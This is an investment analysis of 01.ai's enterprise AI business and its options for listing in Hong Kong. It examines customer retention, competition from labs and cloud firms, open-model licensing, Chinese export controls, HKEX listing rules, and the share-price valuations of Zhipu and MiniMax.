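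To judge the orders, investors need the value of signed contracts that 01.ai has not yet recognised as revenue, the amount it expects to recognise each year, and a record of cancellations. These figures would also show whether the 1.5 billion yuan is a target or a total. A breakdown of unpaid bills by age would give early warning of SenseTime's problem. Investors should also ask how much business comes from clients that may have other reasons to buy, such as the egg-farming venture with Charoen Pokphand or organisations connected to 01.ai's new state shareholders in Hangzhou.

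The equivalent test for a lab is how much its customers from a year ago spend today, and how much of the change comes from price. If those customers keep increasing their spending after a cheaper rival appears, easy switching is less of a threat to the lab than Lee suggests.

01.ai's first annual results should provide some of the missing figures around the time the pre-IPO round closes. Revenue of about 750 million yuan for 2026 would be encouraging. But investors would still need the schedule of unfinished contracts, because 01.ai could reach that total partly by completing work it sold in 2025, even if new orders had begun to slow.

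## Whether a company can keep its customers without its own model

01.ai's subscriptions are worth far more if clients renew them year after year. Kai-Fu Lee believes clients will do so even though 01.ai doesn't make the models they use. He has made the argument in pieces, over many interviews:

1. Open-weight models stay close behind the best closed ones and cost much less.
2. The top model changes every few months, so clients want to be free to switch.
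3. No model knows how a particular company works. Somebody has to map its people, records and decisions, and the map keeps its value when the client changes models.
4. Most of the profit will therefore go to the companies that know the client's business.

In *开源是实现主权AI的第三条路* (2026), an interview with the research institute of the French consultancy Capgemini, Lee said that open models have usually trailed closed ones by six to nine months, and that Chinese models may cost a sixth to a tenth as much as American ones. By September he put the cost at a third to a tenth, as 吴 (2026) reported in *创新工场李开复*. At 01.ai's July launch he said that the price of using a model of any given ability had fallen 175-fold, according to 智东西. Cheaper models save 01.ai money because it has to run them for its clients, but its competitors save just as much.

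The map therefore matters more to the argument. Lee told 宋 that rivals will copy AI agents and clients will replace their tools, but that a supplier can last if it becomes part of a client's core business. The map records who reports to whom, who makes final decisions and what changes when a vice-president leaves. Much of this was previously only in people's heads, meetings and spreadsheets.

But even if all this is true, the profit goes to 01.ai only if the client can't easily take the map to another supplier. That conflicts with Lee's own sales pitch. 张 reported that Lee's idea of "sovereign AI" includes not depending on any single supplier, which would include 01.ai.

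The invented pump maker pays 01.ai 5 million yuan a year, and after two years a rival offers similar software for 3 million a year. If the rival has to draw a new map and charges 6 million for it, the pump maker needs three years of savings to recover the cost, so it will probably stay. If it can hand over the old map and the move costs 1 million, it recovers the money in six months. 01.ai hasn't published its contract terms, so outsiders can't tell which case is more realistic. Terms that stop clients from handing over the map would best protect 01.ai's revenue, but Lee's advice on sovereignty should lead clients to refuse them.

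### Lee's three-year forecast

In November 2026 Lee predicted that in three years Silicon Valley's AI application companies would probably be worth more in total than its foundation model makers. According to 张, Lee reasons that personal computers made computing cheap, the internet made information cheap, and mobile phones made it cheap to connect people. AI is now making intelligence cheap, and Lee expects the next boom to come from using it on real industrial problems.

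The forecast will be hard to check because Lee didn't say which companies belong in which group. Anthropic makes models, but it also sells Claude Code, a programming tool that would count as an application if another company made it. The model makers also have a large lead, with Anthropic alone worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading later that month, according to the Associated Press.

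Even if Lee is right, the total is a poor guide to how any one company will do. Thousands of application companies could together be worth more than a few labs even if most of the application companies earn very little. The forecast is also about Silicon Valley, and 01.ai has ruled out selling in the United States.

Lee's Capgemini interview in May is hard to reconcile with the forecast. He said there that closed models would make the profits while open models attracted the users, much as Apple may earn more than all the makers of Android phones combined. He also described how Anthropic uses its income from Claude Code to buy computing power and build better models, which bring in more income. He may have changed his mind by November, or he may count Claude Code as an application. If he does count it as one, some of the winning application companies would be the labs themselves, which doesn't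 help a company that has no model.

Dubach's *AI Models Are the New Rebar*, a post on a personal investing blog, is closer to Lee's November view. He expects cheap models to reduce the margins of companies that sell only models and to move value towards applications and distribution. He lists business data and customer relationships among the better defences against competition, which suits 01.ai, but he also lists cloud infrastructure, which it doesn't have. The post is a useful statement of the theory but weak evidence that the shift is happening.

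### Labs and cloud companies in the deployment business

The most serious objection to Lee's argument is that the labs can hire engineers too. In May 2026 OpenAI launched a separate business, the OpenAI Deployment Company, to install AI in clients' core operations. Its partners are 19 investment firms, consultancies and system integrators, led by the private equity firm TPG. OpenAI said buying the consulting firm Tomoro would give the new company about 150 forward-deployed engineers and deployment specialists from the first day. In July the new company agreed to buy a second firm, Northslope, which would bring its engineering staff into the hundreds, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026). By comparison, 01.ai has about 240 employees in total.

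The same month, Anthropic announced a similar company with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) explains that its engineers will help clients find where Claude can be most useful, build custom systems and provide long-term support. Fortune (2026) put the committed capital at about $1.5 billion, roughly forty times 01.ai's 2025 revenue.

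These ventures support Lee's diagnosis, since OpenAI and Anthropic would probably not pay for so many engineers if large companies could put the models to use on their own. But they also undermine his conclusion, because the model makers now want to know the client's business too. Their private equity partners may be able to introduce them to the companies those partners own, which would give them some of the access that 01.ai gets through Lee's personal contacts.

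There isn't much direct competition for now. Anthropic's venture is for mid-sized companies, while 01.ai sells to large ones, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models in mainland China. According to the transcript in 钛媒体, Lee said at the July launch that outside China, American companies concentrate on the United States, Europe and Japan, because an engineer earns them more at a client like General Electric than in a smaller market. He therefore doesn't expect very strong competitors in many of the countries where 01.ai sells. This is plausible while engineers are scarce, but OpenAI is buying whole firms to get more of them.

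01.ai's closer rivals may be its own suppliers. Zhipu makes GLM, one of the models 01.ai adapts, and also sells agents to large companies, although its sales of general-purpose models for clients' own machines have fallen by more than half. Alibaba invested in 01.ai, supplies it with Qwen and now employs most of its former pre-training staff. Alibaba's cloud business also has many large corporate customers, who can rent Qwen directly. Several other cloud companies are to host Zhipu's models. A client willing to use the cloud can get a good model from any of these companies and may need 01.ai only for the map. The cloud companies have a harder time winning clients that insist on keeping everything in-house.

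金融界 argues that 01.ai fills a gap in the market, because labs that sell API access provide only basic intelligence and traditional IT integrators don't understand the latest AI well enough. But the labs are now starting to offer more than basic intelligence, and OpenAI's partnership includes system integrators, which can therefore get help with the AI.

### Working without a research team

黄 warns that 01.ai now depends on open-source developers for its technical progress, which leaves it less protected from competitors. 黄 also counts at least six senior executives who left in the company's first three years. 虎嗅网 reports that a third of the company's desks were empty at its lowest point.

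A company that trains its own model has an advantage when a client's work exposes a weakness in it. Zhipu can use its customers' reports to decide what to fix in the next round of training. 01.ai can fine-tune a model on a client's vocabulary, but if the model loses track halfway through a long job, 01.ai may have to wait for DeepSeek or Alibaba to fix the problem.

01.ai often doesn't have to wait long for a new model, because the Chinese labs release them every few months. It also has more freedom than a company that rents a closed model, because the weights are open and its small remaining technical team can change the model itself. Not having its own model would be a greater disadvantage if clients wanted something the labs had no reason to build, such as better Serbian or an understanding of egg farming. 01.ai's own fine-tuning matters most for those requests, and so does its loss of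 staff.

### Evidence of switching and staying

There is good evidence that developers readily switch models. Fortune (2026) reported that by April 2026 Chinese models had overtaken American ones on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose among hundreds of models. Companies were already moving from expensive models to cheaper Chinese ones before Moonshot released K3 in July, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Dubach explains that common interfaces have made it easier to move ordinary model calls between providers.

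This supports Lee's view that model makers can't count on loyalty, but it doesn't show that clients stay with the company that installs the model. OpenRouter's users are also a poor guide to how a manufacturer that has connected a model to its order book will behave, because the manufacturer has to test a new model on its own records before it can trust the answers.

The only public evidence of customer loyalty at 01.ai is Lee's remark to staff about repeat purchases. The newest products can't have a renewal rate yet. Wance went on sale in July 2026, so a client that bought a one-year subscription at the launch won't decide whether to renew until July 2027, months after 01.ai's first annual results should come out. Investors in the pre-IPO round will probably have to judge loyalty from older products, which 01.ai sold before it had the software that is supposed to keep clients from leaving.

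### Which models 01.ai can still download

Lee's argument also assumes that other companies will keep giving away good models. Most of the leading Chinese developers still do, but some have added conditions:

| Model | Open weights? | Known conditions or limits |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Yes | Separate agreement for businesses that earn over $20 million in twelve months from selling access |
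| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Yes, since 4 November | Moonshot left cyberattack material out of the training |
| Newest GLM models | Yes | Very large cloud platforms need a commercial licence |
| Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B (February 2026) | Yes | Small enough to run on one consumer graphics card |
| Qwen4-Max (November 2026) | No | |

Alibaba said that Qwen4-Max rivals OpenAI's and Anthropic's models but didn't release the model's weights, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). 01.ai therefore needs Alibaba's agreement to install the model on a client's machines. Alibaba could instead offer it to the same client directly, and 01.ai would have no product to match it.

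Lee told Capgemini that Chinese companies publish their models because they can't win in the market for closed ones. A company that comes to believe it can win there has less reason to publish. Alibaba may have reached that point, and others could follow. In *彭博社专访李开复* (2025), a Chinese transcript of an interview with Bloomberg, Lee predicted that Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu would keep paying for AI because it matters to their main businesses in shopping, search and social media. That is a good reason to expect more models from them, though those models may not be free.

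01.ai doesn't need every developer to keep releasing its weights, because 01.ai's software works with several models and one good open model may be enough. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on 3 December on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. DeepSeek also remains a likely source, since the commercial investors that bought stakes in June have no votes and so can't use them to make it charge for its weights.

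Licence fees are a more immediate risk than a complete end to open models. K3's licence sets a revenue threshold of $20 million, counting only revenue from K3. 01.ai's total revenue was about $35 million in 2025, and it is unclear whether installing the model as part of a larger system counts as selling access to it. If more labs adopt such terms, 01.ai will have to start paying for models it now gets free, and the faster its sales grow, the sooner that will happen.

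### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or APIs. The draft would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplify licensing for other open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

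The draft could affect 01.ai more than a lab that sells API access. If an insurer in Serbia hired 01.ai, 01.ai would install a model on the insurer's own servers in Belgrade, and the draft would cover that export if the model were restricted. The controls wouldn't apply if the insurer used Moonshot's model over the internet instead.

The exemption should protect the original model if 01.ai downloaded it from a public release, but it may not protect what 01.ai adds. A version fine-tuned for the insurer isn't public, and neither is the Wance software, whose agents might fall under one of the listed technologies. 01.ai might reduce the problem by doing the fine-tuning in Belgrade, so that less technology crosses the border, but the authorities could still treat its engineers' know-how as an export. If the final list restricts only the most powerful models, 01.ai could use smaller ones and avoid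 most of the trouble.

Even if 01.ai is sure to get a licence, waiting two months for approval could push a client's acceptance of the system, and the revenue that depends on it, into the next quarter. Roughly half of 01.ai's business is abroad, so such delays could cause it to miss Lee's target of breaking even in a single quarter.

The controls also weaken the promise that clients can change models whenever they like. The insurer can keep using its current model, but if the next Chinese model needs a licence, Beijing has a say in when the insurer can switch to it, and buyers who worry about sovereignty will probably notice.

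### Buyers outside China

Lee says demand abroad is strong. He told 吴 in September that this was the best moment for Chinese AI companies to expand overseas, because many countries are still at the chatbot stage and barely know about agents. He also told 宋 that governments fear being controlled by whoever controls the models, data and applications.

He recommends that most countries take an open model and continue training it on their own language, laws and values. He compares this to adding toppings to a frozen pizza instead of growing the wheat. He told Capgemini that it might cost a few million dollars, while training from scratch would cost hundreds of millions. This approach can bring in business such as 01.ai's work on Kazakhstan's national model.

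The same fears can count against a Chinese supplier. Lee told Capgemini that companies in many countries worry about their data helping to train another country's model. 01.ai therefore keeps each client's data in the client's own country, and Lee told reporters in July that it couldn't win orders otherwise. The company seems able to reassure some buyers outside the United States. Lee said that Europe was not a priority either, though The Next Web lists it among 01.ai's markets. The company is building up its Serbian, English and Kazakh, so some of its European business may be outside the European Union.

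American companies are using more and more Chinese models, although Lee considers American buyers too wary of Chinese software. Nolan (2026) reported the trend in August in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*. In November, the Republican chairs of two U.S. House committees named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the users, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

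Lee can still be right about 01.ai. A company that downloads a Chinese model can run it on its own machines with its own engineers, without dealing with the developer. 01.ai asks clients to let its staff in and to connect its software to their contracts, accounts and messages, which takes much more trust. The popularity of Chinese models in America therefore doesn't give 01.ai a market there. It may even produce new competitors, because a client wary of Chinese companies could hire an American or European firm to install DeepSeek.

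The House chairs call the use of these models a security risk and want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Such a rule could affect 01.ai indirectly. A multinational that also sells to the American government might avoid Chinese models in all its offices for simplicity, and 01.ai's clients include an international energy company and a multinational insurer.

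The chairs also warn that removing Chinese models later would take years. If they are right, a model built into a company's operations is harder to replace than Lee suggests. That would help both 01.ai and the labs keep their existing clients.

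## What the Hong Kong and Shanghai exchanges require

01.ai can list in Hong Kong without making a profit. Zhipu and MiniMax did so under Chapter 18C, a set of rules for specialist technology companies that may not meet the ordinary financial tests, according to *Tech pioneers flocking to Hong Kong thanks to revamped listing rules* (Ng, 2026).

Chapter 18C suits a lab that spends most of its money on research. An early profit doesn't help a company qualify under it, and it sets a minimum for research spending that 01.ai might one day fall below. But if 01.ai's revenue grows enough in 2026, it can qualify under the ordinary rules, which have no research requirement.

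### The tests in force

HKEX, the company that runs the Hong Kong exchange, sets out three ways to qualify for the main board in *Chapter 8 Equity Securities Qualifications for Listing*. Chapter 18C adds two more, one for "commercial" companies, whose revenue reached HK$250 million in the last audited year, and one for "pre-commercial" companies, whose revenue did not.

| Route | Minimum revenue, last audited year | Minimum market value | Minimum research share of operating spending | Profit or cash flow |
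|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main board, profit test | – | HK$500 million | – | Profit of HK$35 million in the last year and HK$45 million in the two years before it |
| Main board, cash-flow test | HK$500 million | HK$2 billion | – | HK$100 million of operating cash flow over three years |
| Main board, revenue test | HK$500 million | HK$4 billion | – | – |
| 18C, commercial | HK$250 million | HK$4 billion | 15% | – |
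| 18C, pre-commercial | – | HK$8 billion | 30% with revenue of at least HK$150 million, otherwise 50% | – |

HKEX's *Joint Announcement of the SFC and the Exchange* (2024) temporarily lowered the minimum market values for Chapter 18C from HK$6 billion and HK$10 billion for companies that apply by 31 August 2027.

The research test in HKEX's *New Specialist Technology Company Listing Rules* (2023) uses a company's spending on developing its specialist products, divided by its total operating expenditure. This ratio has to reach the minimum in at least two of the three years before listing, and over the three years together.

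Chapter 18C also requires money from experienced outside investors. As a benchmark, the exchange looks for two to five of them who invested at least a year before the application. Together they should hold 10 per cent of the company or have put in HK$1.5 billion, and at least two should each hold 3 per cent or have put in HK$450 million. According to the legal directory Global Law Experts, all such investors must own a combined 10 to 25 per cent by the time of listing, depending on the company's type and value.

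Before the exchange changed these rules on 24 July 2026, a company that could pass a main-board test had to use the ordinary route. It can now choose Chapter 18C without meeting the outside-investor requirement, though it must still meet the chapter's research test. HKEX explains in its *Listing Framework Competitiveness Review* (2026) that it dropped the investor requirement for these companies because passing an ordinary test is already a strong sign of a viable business.

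### 01.ai as a worked example

01.ai's 2025 revenue was 250 million yuan, or about HK$279 million at seven yuan and HK$7.80 to the US dollar. This revenue exceeds the commercial threshold of HK$250 million by about HK$29 million, or about a tenth of the total.

That margin is thin because, according to the law firm Howse Williams's *Corporate News Alert*, only revenue from the specialist technology business counts. If the exchange excluded more than 26 million yuan of revenue from hardware that 01.ai sold with its software, for example, the 2025 figure would fall short.

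For a 2027 listing, the exchange would probably look at 2026 revenue. The main board's revenue threshold is HK$500 million, or about 450 million yuan, and 01.ai's order target might produce between 250 million and 750 million yuan. If its revenue reaches the threshold, 01.ai could pass the revenue test and avoid the research and outside-investor requirements of Chapter 18C. Otherwise, it would need to list under that chapter.

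Meeting Lee's target of a break-even quarter in 2027 would not satisfy the profit test, which covers three full years. It might persuade investors to buy the shares, but only more revenue would give 01.ai a wider choice of listing routes.

01.ai's 2023 valuation of $1 billion equals HK$7.8 billion. That is nearly twice the minimum for a commercial company but just short of the HK$8 billion minimum for a pre-commercial one. If 01.ai missed the revenue threshold, it would need a slightly higher valuation and more research spending.

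Research spending is harder to judge. 01.ai was still training large models in 2024, and that year would count towards a listing in 2027 but not towards one based on the 2027 accounts. These figures are invented:

| Year | Research (million yuan) | Operating spending (million yuan) | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 300 | 500 | 60% |
| 2025 | 54 | 300 | 18% |
| 2026 | 40 | 400 | 10% |
| 2027 | 50 | 500 | 10% |

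This company passes in two of the three years from 2024 to 2026, with an overall share of 33 per cent. From 2025 to 2027 it passes in only one year, and its overall share is 12 per cent. A one-year delay would make it ineligible under Chapter 18C, even though its business had hardly changed.

The real 01.ai may well be safer than this, since 15 per cent is a low share for a software company. Programmers who develop Wance should count as research staff, but engineers who adapt it for a single client may not, because their pay is a cost of delivering that contract. The labs are not at risk of falling short. At Zhipu, research made up more than 85 per cent of spending on research, sales and administration in the first half of 2026.

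The change of business could also cause a problem. According to Howse Williams, Chapter 18C requires a company to have spent three years in its current line of business, and its revenue should normally be rising. 01.ai was founded in May 2023 and completes its third full financial year in December 2026, which may be one reason Lee wants to list after that date. If the exchange decided that 01.ai had started a new business when it gave up training in 2025, the company would not meet the three-year requirement until at least the end of 2027. 01.ai could reply that it had business clients in China before the change and still sells AI to them.

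Hangzhou's investment can't count toward the one-year benchmark until late October 2027, a year after the deal, and the lower market-value limits will have expired by then. 01.ai would have to rely on Alibaba's cloud unit and its other backers from 2023 and 2024.

01.ai's eligibility under Chapter 18C depends on its 2026 revenue, its research spending in each year, the size of its early investors' stakes, and whether the exchange accepts that it has stayed in the same business. All four remain unknown until the company publishes a listing document.

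### Offshore holding structures

01.ai also has to change who legally owns the business. Many Chinese start-ups that raised dollars from foreign funds set up a chain of companies like this one:

1. The founders and investors own shares in a company registered in the Cayman Islands.
2. The Cayman company owns a company in Hong Kong.
3. The Hong Kong company owns a subsidiary in mainland China.
4. The subsidiary owns the business that employs the staff and signs the contracts, or controls it through agreements where Chinese law limits foreign ownership.

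In a red-chip listing, the public buys shares in the group's top holding company. Foreign funds like this because they can buy and sell those shares outside China's currency controls.

To unwind the chain, the company moves its shareholders from the Cayman company at the top to the mainland business at the bottom. A fund with 10 per cent of the Cayman company might swap its shares for 10 per cent of the mainland business, or be bought out for cash. The company also has to end any control agreements, bring home patents and money held offshore, and replace employees' share options. Each step can lead to tax bills and negotiations with investors. The mainland business then becomes a joint-stock company, which can issue shares to the public, and sells shares in Hong Kong, known as H shares.

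In March 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Clamps Down on Key Route to Hong Kong IPOs After Boom* reported that regulators were discouraging red-chip applications but had not banned them. The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) confirmed that it had told some companies to unwind their red-chip structures. Khaleej Times' *Hong Kong IPO pipeline set to suffer amid Beijing's scrutiny* (2026) added that this could delay some listings by at least six months, and that regulators wanted more oversight of how companies used the proceeds. Regulators would also find it easier to see when foreign investors sold their shares, because selling shares in a mainland company may fall under China's foreign-exchange rules, as a lawyer explained in ION Analytics' *Chinese regulators tighten red-chip IPOs control to close longstanding loopholes*.

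Moonshot's restructuring has the clearest link to the regulators, since The Information says it came after they changed their approach. StepFun became a joint-stock company in April, according to CnTechPost. That was only a month after the first reports, so it had probably begun the process earlier, perhaps after a private warning. 01.ai was still unwinding in July, and its foreign backers from 2024 will have to decide whether they want shares that may be harder to convert back into dollars.

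Zhipu avoided all this because it was already a mainland joint-stock company, which also makes its planned second listing in Shanghai simpler. MiniMax appears to have listed through an offshore company, since it reports in dollars and its early investors held preferred shares, both of which are common in such structures. If so, it listed two months before the restrictions became public, and 01.ai can no longer count on the same route.

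### The STAR Market

DeepSeek's planned listing in Shanghai depends on different rules. The STAR Market's fifth listing standard is for companies that may have neither profit nor much revenue. When the market opened in 2019, this standard required an expected market value of at least 4 billion yuan, a large potential market and, outside medicine, a clear technological advantage. Drug developers were its main users.

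In June 2026 the CSRC's chairman, Wu Qing, said the regulator would extend the fifth standard to AI and support "high-quality AI large model companies" in going public, according to Global Times' *China's top securities regulator to expand support for IPOs in AI field* (2026). DeepSeek's reported valuation of about $74 billion is more than a hundred times the 2019 minimum. DeepSeek has published no accounts, so it is not known whether it makes a loss, but a loss need not prevent a listing under this standard.

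Once 01.ai becomes a mainland company, it could in principle apply to list in Shanghai too. But it would have a weaker claim to the regulator's support than DeepSeek, because it no longer makes its own large models.

### The remaining steps for 01.ai

After the unwinding, 01.ai's route to a Hong Kong listing should look like this:

1. **Audit the accounts.** The auditors report on 2024, 2025 and 2026. The latest accounts can't be more than six months old when the company issues its listing document, so the December 2026 figures are good until the end of June 2027.
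2. **Apply to the exchange.** A sponsor, usually an investment bank, submits the application with a draft listing document. If the draft is too incomplete, the exchange sends it back, publishes the reasons and the names of the advisers, and makes the company wait at least eight weeks. An accepted application now stays valid for 12 months instead of six, provided regulators have raised no major unresolved concerns, under HKEX's *The Exchange to Extend Validity Period of New Listing Applications* (2026).
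3. **File with the CSRC.** Mainland regulators treat Hong Kong as overseas, so 01.ai needs their clearance as well. They have begun to enforce the rule. In April 2026 the CSRC was preparing its first fine for a company that listed overseas without registering, China Daily's *China to issue first fine for overseas listing rule breach* (2026) reported.
4. **Pass the hearing.** Once 01.ai has answered the regulators' questions, the exchange's listing committee decides whether it can go ahead.
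5. **Publish the details.** 01.ai then has to release a nearly complete version of its listing document.
6. **Set the price.** Banks collect orders from investors and agree a price with the company. Under Chapter 18C, at least half the shares on offer must go to large investors who are independent of the company and don't already own shares in it. Hangzhou therefore couldn't prop up a weak offering by buying most of it.

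Outsiders may not see 01.ai's full accounts until the fifth step. Since July 2026, any applicant can keep its draft private until after the hearing, and the exchange can no longer force it to publish the draft if news of the application leaks, according to the law firm Charltons in *Revised HKEX Listing Rules Take Effect on 24 July 2026* (2026). Lee will have to talk less freely about the plan once 01.ai applies, because the exchange normally delays an application if it believes the company has let out information about the listing.

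The six-month limit on accounts could also affect the timetable. If 01.ai finishes its audit in March 2027 and applies in April, it has less than three months to get through both regulators. It will probably need longer and have to audit part of 2027 as well. Before deciding whether to buy, investors would then see accounts for part of the year in which Lee has promised a break-even quarter.

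## What investors have paid for model labs and enterprise AI companies

To list under Chapter 18C on its 2025 revenue, 01.ai would need a market value of at least HK$4 billion, about 14 times that revenue. Whether investors would pay that much depends on which company they compare it with, and when. Zhipu was worth about 250 times its yearly sales at the end of August 2026 and about 72 times on 24 November, using the same sales figure. Deepexi, a Beijing software company close to 01.ai in size and business, went public in October 2025 at roughly 33 times sales. At that ratio, 01.ai would be worth about $1.2 billion, slightly more than in 2023.

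### Share prices since January

Both listed labs rose to many times their offer prices in the first half of 2026 and then lost most of the gain.

| 2026 | Zhipu (HK$) | MiniMax (HK$) |
|---|---|---|
| January, offer price | 116.20 | 165 |
| March, MiniMax's peak | – | 1,330 |
| 8 May, during trading | 920 | 748 |
| 22 June, Zhipu's peak | 2,980 | – |
| 27 August, midday | – | 314 |
| 31 August, close | 1,195 | – |
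| 13 November, during trading | 412.20 | – |
| 24 November, during trading | 329.40 | – |
| 25 November, MiniMax's lowest close | – | 87.40 |
| 7 December, midday | – | 175.20 |

Neither company appears to have split its shares, which would have lowered the price without changing the value of investors' holdings. MiniMax was worth HK$61.8 billion at midday on 7 December, according to *大模型龙头，暴涨超18%* (伊, 2026). At HK$175.20 a share, that is about 352 million shares, which fits the 11 per cent increase from the July share sale. Lv reported a gain of 353 per cent since the listing, so the May price also fits an offer price of HK$165 that has not been adjusted for a split. Zhipu's shares still have a face value of 0.1 yuan, as they did in January.

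Zhipu's peak came shortly after it released GLM-5.2, which ranked second on Code Arena's list for building web pages, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (Feng, 2026, *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release*). But customers couldn't use Fable 5 at the time, because the US Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models on 12 June. The models returned on 1 July (Lawfare, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*). Dina (2026), in *Zhipu share sale*, cites Fable 5's absence as one reason Zhipu had such a good opportunity to raise money.

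Zhipu's shares fell by more than 15 per cent on 2 July, the day after Anthropic's models came back. They had already dropped by more than 10 per cent on 26 June, so Fable 5's return can't explain the whole decline. Some buyers had probably paid for the advantage Zhipu gained while Anthropic's models were unavailable, which lasted less than three weeks.

MiniMax's shares began to fall quickly after it released its M3 model on 1 June, according to *MiniMax股价冲高回落，新一代大模型M4完成国产芯片推理部署* in the Chinese securities newspaper 证券时报. The article attributes the fall to the end of lock-ups, larger losses, competition and a shortage of computing power. In October MiniMax released a new text model at much lower prices, and within two days its shares were trading below the January offer price, 财新网 reported.

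By the close on 25 November, investors who bought in the January offering had lost almost half their money. Zhipu's January investors still had nearly three times their money at its 24 November share price, the latest in the table. Zhipu's shares have risen somewhat since then. They were up more than 20 per cent at one point on 27 November, and closed more than 3 per cent higher on 3 December and more than 2 per cent higher the next day.

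### Few tradable shares and the end of lock-ups

A company's market value is its latest share price multiplied by all its shares, including those their holders can't sell yet. Zhipu had about 446 million shares in June but had sold only about 43 million of them to the public. At the peak price, the company was worth about HK$1.3 trillion, and the shares sold in the offering were worth less than a tenth of that. Some of those shares were probably locked up too, because large investors who commit to an offering in advance usually agree to hold their shares for six months.

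With so few shares for sale, a few eager buyers can raise the price a lot. Early holders who think the price is far too high can't sell, and other sceptics struggle to borrow shares to bet against the company. Zhipu and MiniMax were also the only two listed companies of their kind in Hong Kong, where the financial press calls them the "twin heroes" of large models. A fund that wanted to invest in a Chinese lab and couldn't get into a private round had to buy shares in one of them.

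Zhipu itself gained from this. Hong Kong's rules generally stop a newly listed company from issuing more shares for six months, and Zhipu launched its HK$31.4 billion sale on 9 July, the day after that period ended. New shares dilute existing owners, so a large sale often pushes the price down. Zhipu's shares rose on the day of the launch, according to *Shares soar as Zhipu AI and Iluvatar CoreX launch secondary placements* (Cao, 2026), then fell by almost 9 per cent the next day.

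More Zhipu shares can now be traded. The company's exchange filing for November, *股份发行人证券变动的月报表2026年11月* (2026), lists 487.6 million shares, about 22 million more than at the end of August, presumably because of the September sale. Across its January, July and September sales, Zhipu has sold about 85 million new shares, or 17 per cent of the company.

A much larger number of Zhipu shares may become tradable soon. The filing divides the company's shares into 263.1 million listed in Hong Kong and 224.5 million unlisted. If the listed total includes the 85 million new shares, the other 178 million belong to earlier investors. Chinese company law normally bars such investors from selling for a year after a company lists, in Zhipu's case until 8 January 2027. The supply of tradable shares could then triple in a day. Holders won't have to sell right away, but venture capital funds must eventually,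 and many of them bought at prices far below even November's.

MiniMax's shares also moved for reasons unrelated to its accounts. It was due to join the Hang Seng China Enterprises Index on 7 December, so funds tracking the index had to buy its shares around then. On 3 December the shares rose by more than 19 per cent (马, 2026, *港股大模型“双雄”齐涨，MINIMAX涨超19%*). MiniMax did not release its new flagship model, M4, until that evening. The next day the shares rose by as much as 48 per cent before closing about 17 per cent higher.

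M4 gave investors a good reason to buy because it runs on Chinese chips from Huawei and Alibaba, as 每日经济新闻's *股价大涨超40%！MiniMax，重磅发布* (2026) explains, and MiniMax had been short of computing power. The company did not train M4 on those chips. But the gain before the release must have come from something else, such as index funds, early rumours or a general recovery in technology shares. The prospect of index buying wasn't enough by itself to lift the shares, since MiniMax fell to its record low five days after the index compiler announced the change on 20 November. From that low to midday on 7 December, the shares doubled in less than two weeks, and MiniMax published no accounts in that time.

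The wider market also had a large effect. On 13 November, Zhipu fell by more than 10 per cent and MiniMax by more than 8 per cent while Hong Kong's technology index lost 3 per cent, 曾 (2026) reported in *港股持续低迷 恒科跌超3% 智谱又创新低了！*. A week later, Zhipu lost another 10 per cent in a morning, according to 每日经济新闻's *智谱港股跌超10%* (2026). Neither report mentions any news about Zhipu's sales.

### Zhipu's price-to-sales ratio on 31 August

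At the end of August, Zhipu's shares were worth HK$556.4 billion, or about $71 billion. That was about 44 times its August ARR of $1.6 billion. Doubling its first-half revenue gives about $284 million a year, and the shares were worth about 250 times that.

The ratios differ because Zhipu took in five to six times as much in August as in an average month of the first half. The ratio of 44 assumes that customers will keep spending at August's rate for a year, while the ratio of 250 leaves out all growth since June. Zhipu's recognised revenue for the twelve months to June, a stricter measure, was just under 1.5 billion yuan, which gives a ratio of about 320.

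Even the lowest of these ratios required much more growth. Suppose Zhipu eventually grows more slowly and trades at ten times sales, which would still be a generous price for a software company. It would need yearly sales of $7.1 billion, more than four times the August rate, just to keep its August value. For an investor to earn 15 per cent a year for five years, the company's value would have to double, which would require sales of about $14 billion. Sales would have to grow by about 55 per cent a year from the August rate, and faster still if the company issued new shares.

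If Zhipu meets its year-end ARR target of $3 billion, a multiple of ten times sales would value it at $30 billion, less than half its August valuation. Buyers in August were therefore counting on several more years of fast growth after it met the target.

The ratios had changed completely by late November:

| Company and date | Market value | Multiple of latest reported ARR | Multiple of first-half revenue, doubled |
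|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, 31 August | $71 billion | 44 | 250 |
| Zhipu, 24 November | $20.5 billion | 11 | 72 |
| MiniMax, 27 August | $14.1 billion | 18 | 60 |
| MiniMax, 25 November | $3.9 billion | 5 | 17 |
| MiniMax, 7 December | $7.9 billion | 10 | 34 |

The lower ratios come almost entirely from lower share prices. Zhipu's last reported ARR, from mid-September, was higher than August's. Investors may now expect slower growth or thinner margins, or they may have become less willing to pay for distant profits. The labs' accounts for the second half of the year should help to distinguish between these explanations. 虎嗅网 said in September that the API's gross margin and the adjusted loss would be the most important figures in Zhipu's next accounts.

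Zhipu's business was even cheaper in November than the ratio of 11 suggests, because each share also includes a part of the company's cash. Zhipu had about $0.6 billion at the end of June, according to 虎嗅网, and has raised about $9 billion since. Subtracting the $3 billion of convertible bonds leaves $6.6 billion, less whatever it has spent since June. On that basis, investors on 24 November were paying about $14 billion for the business itself, or 8 times ARR.

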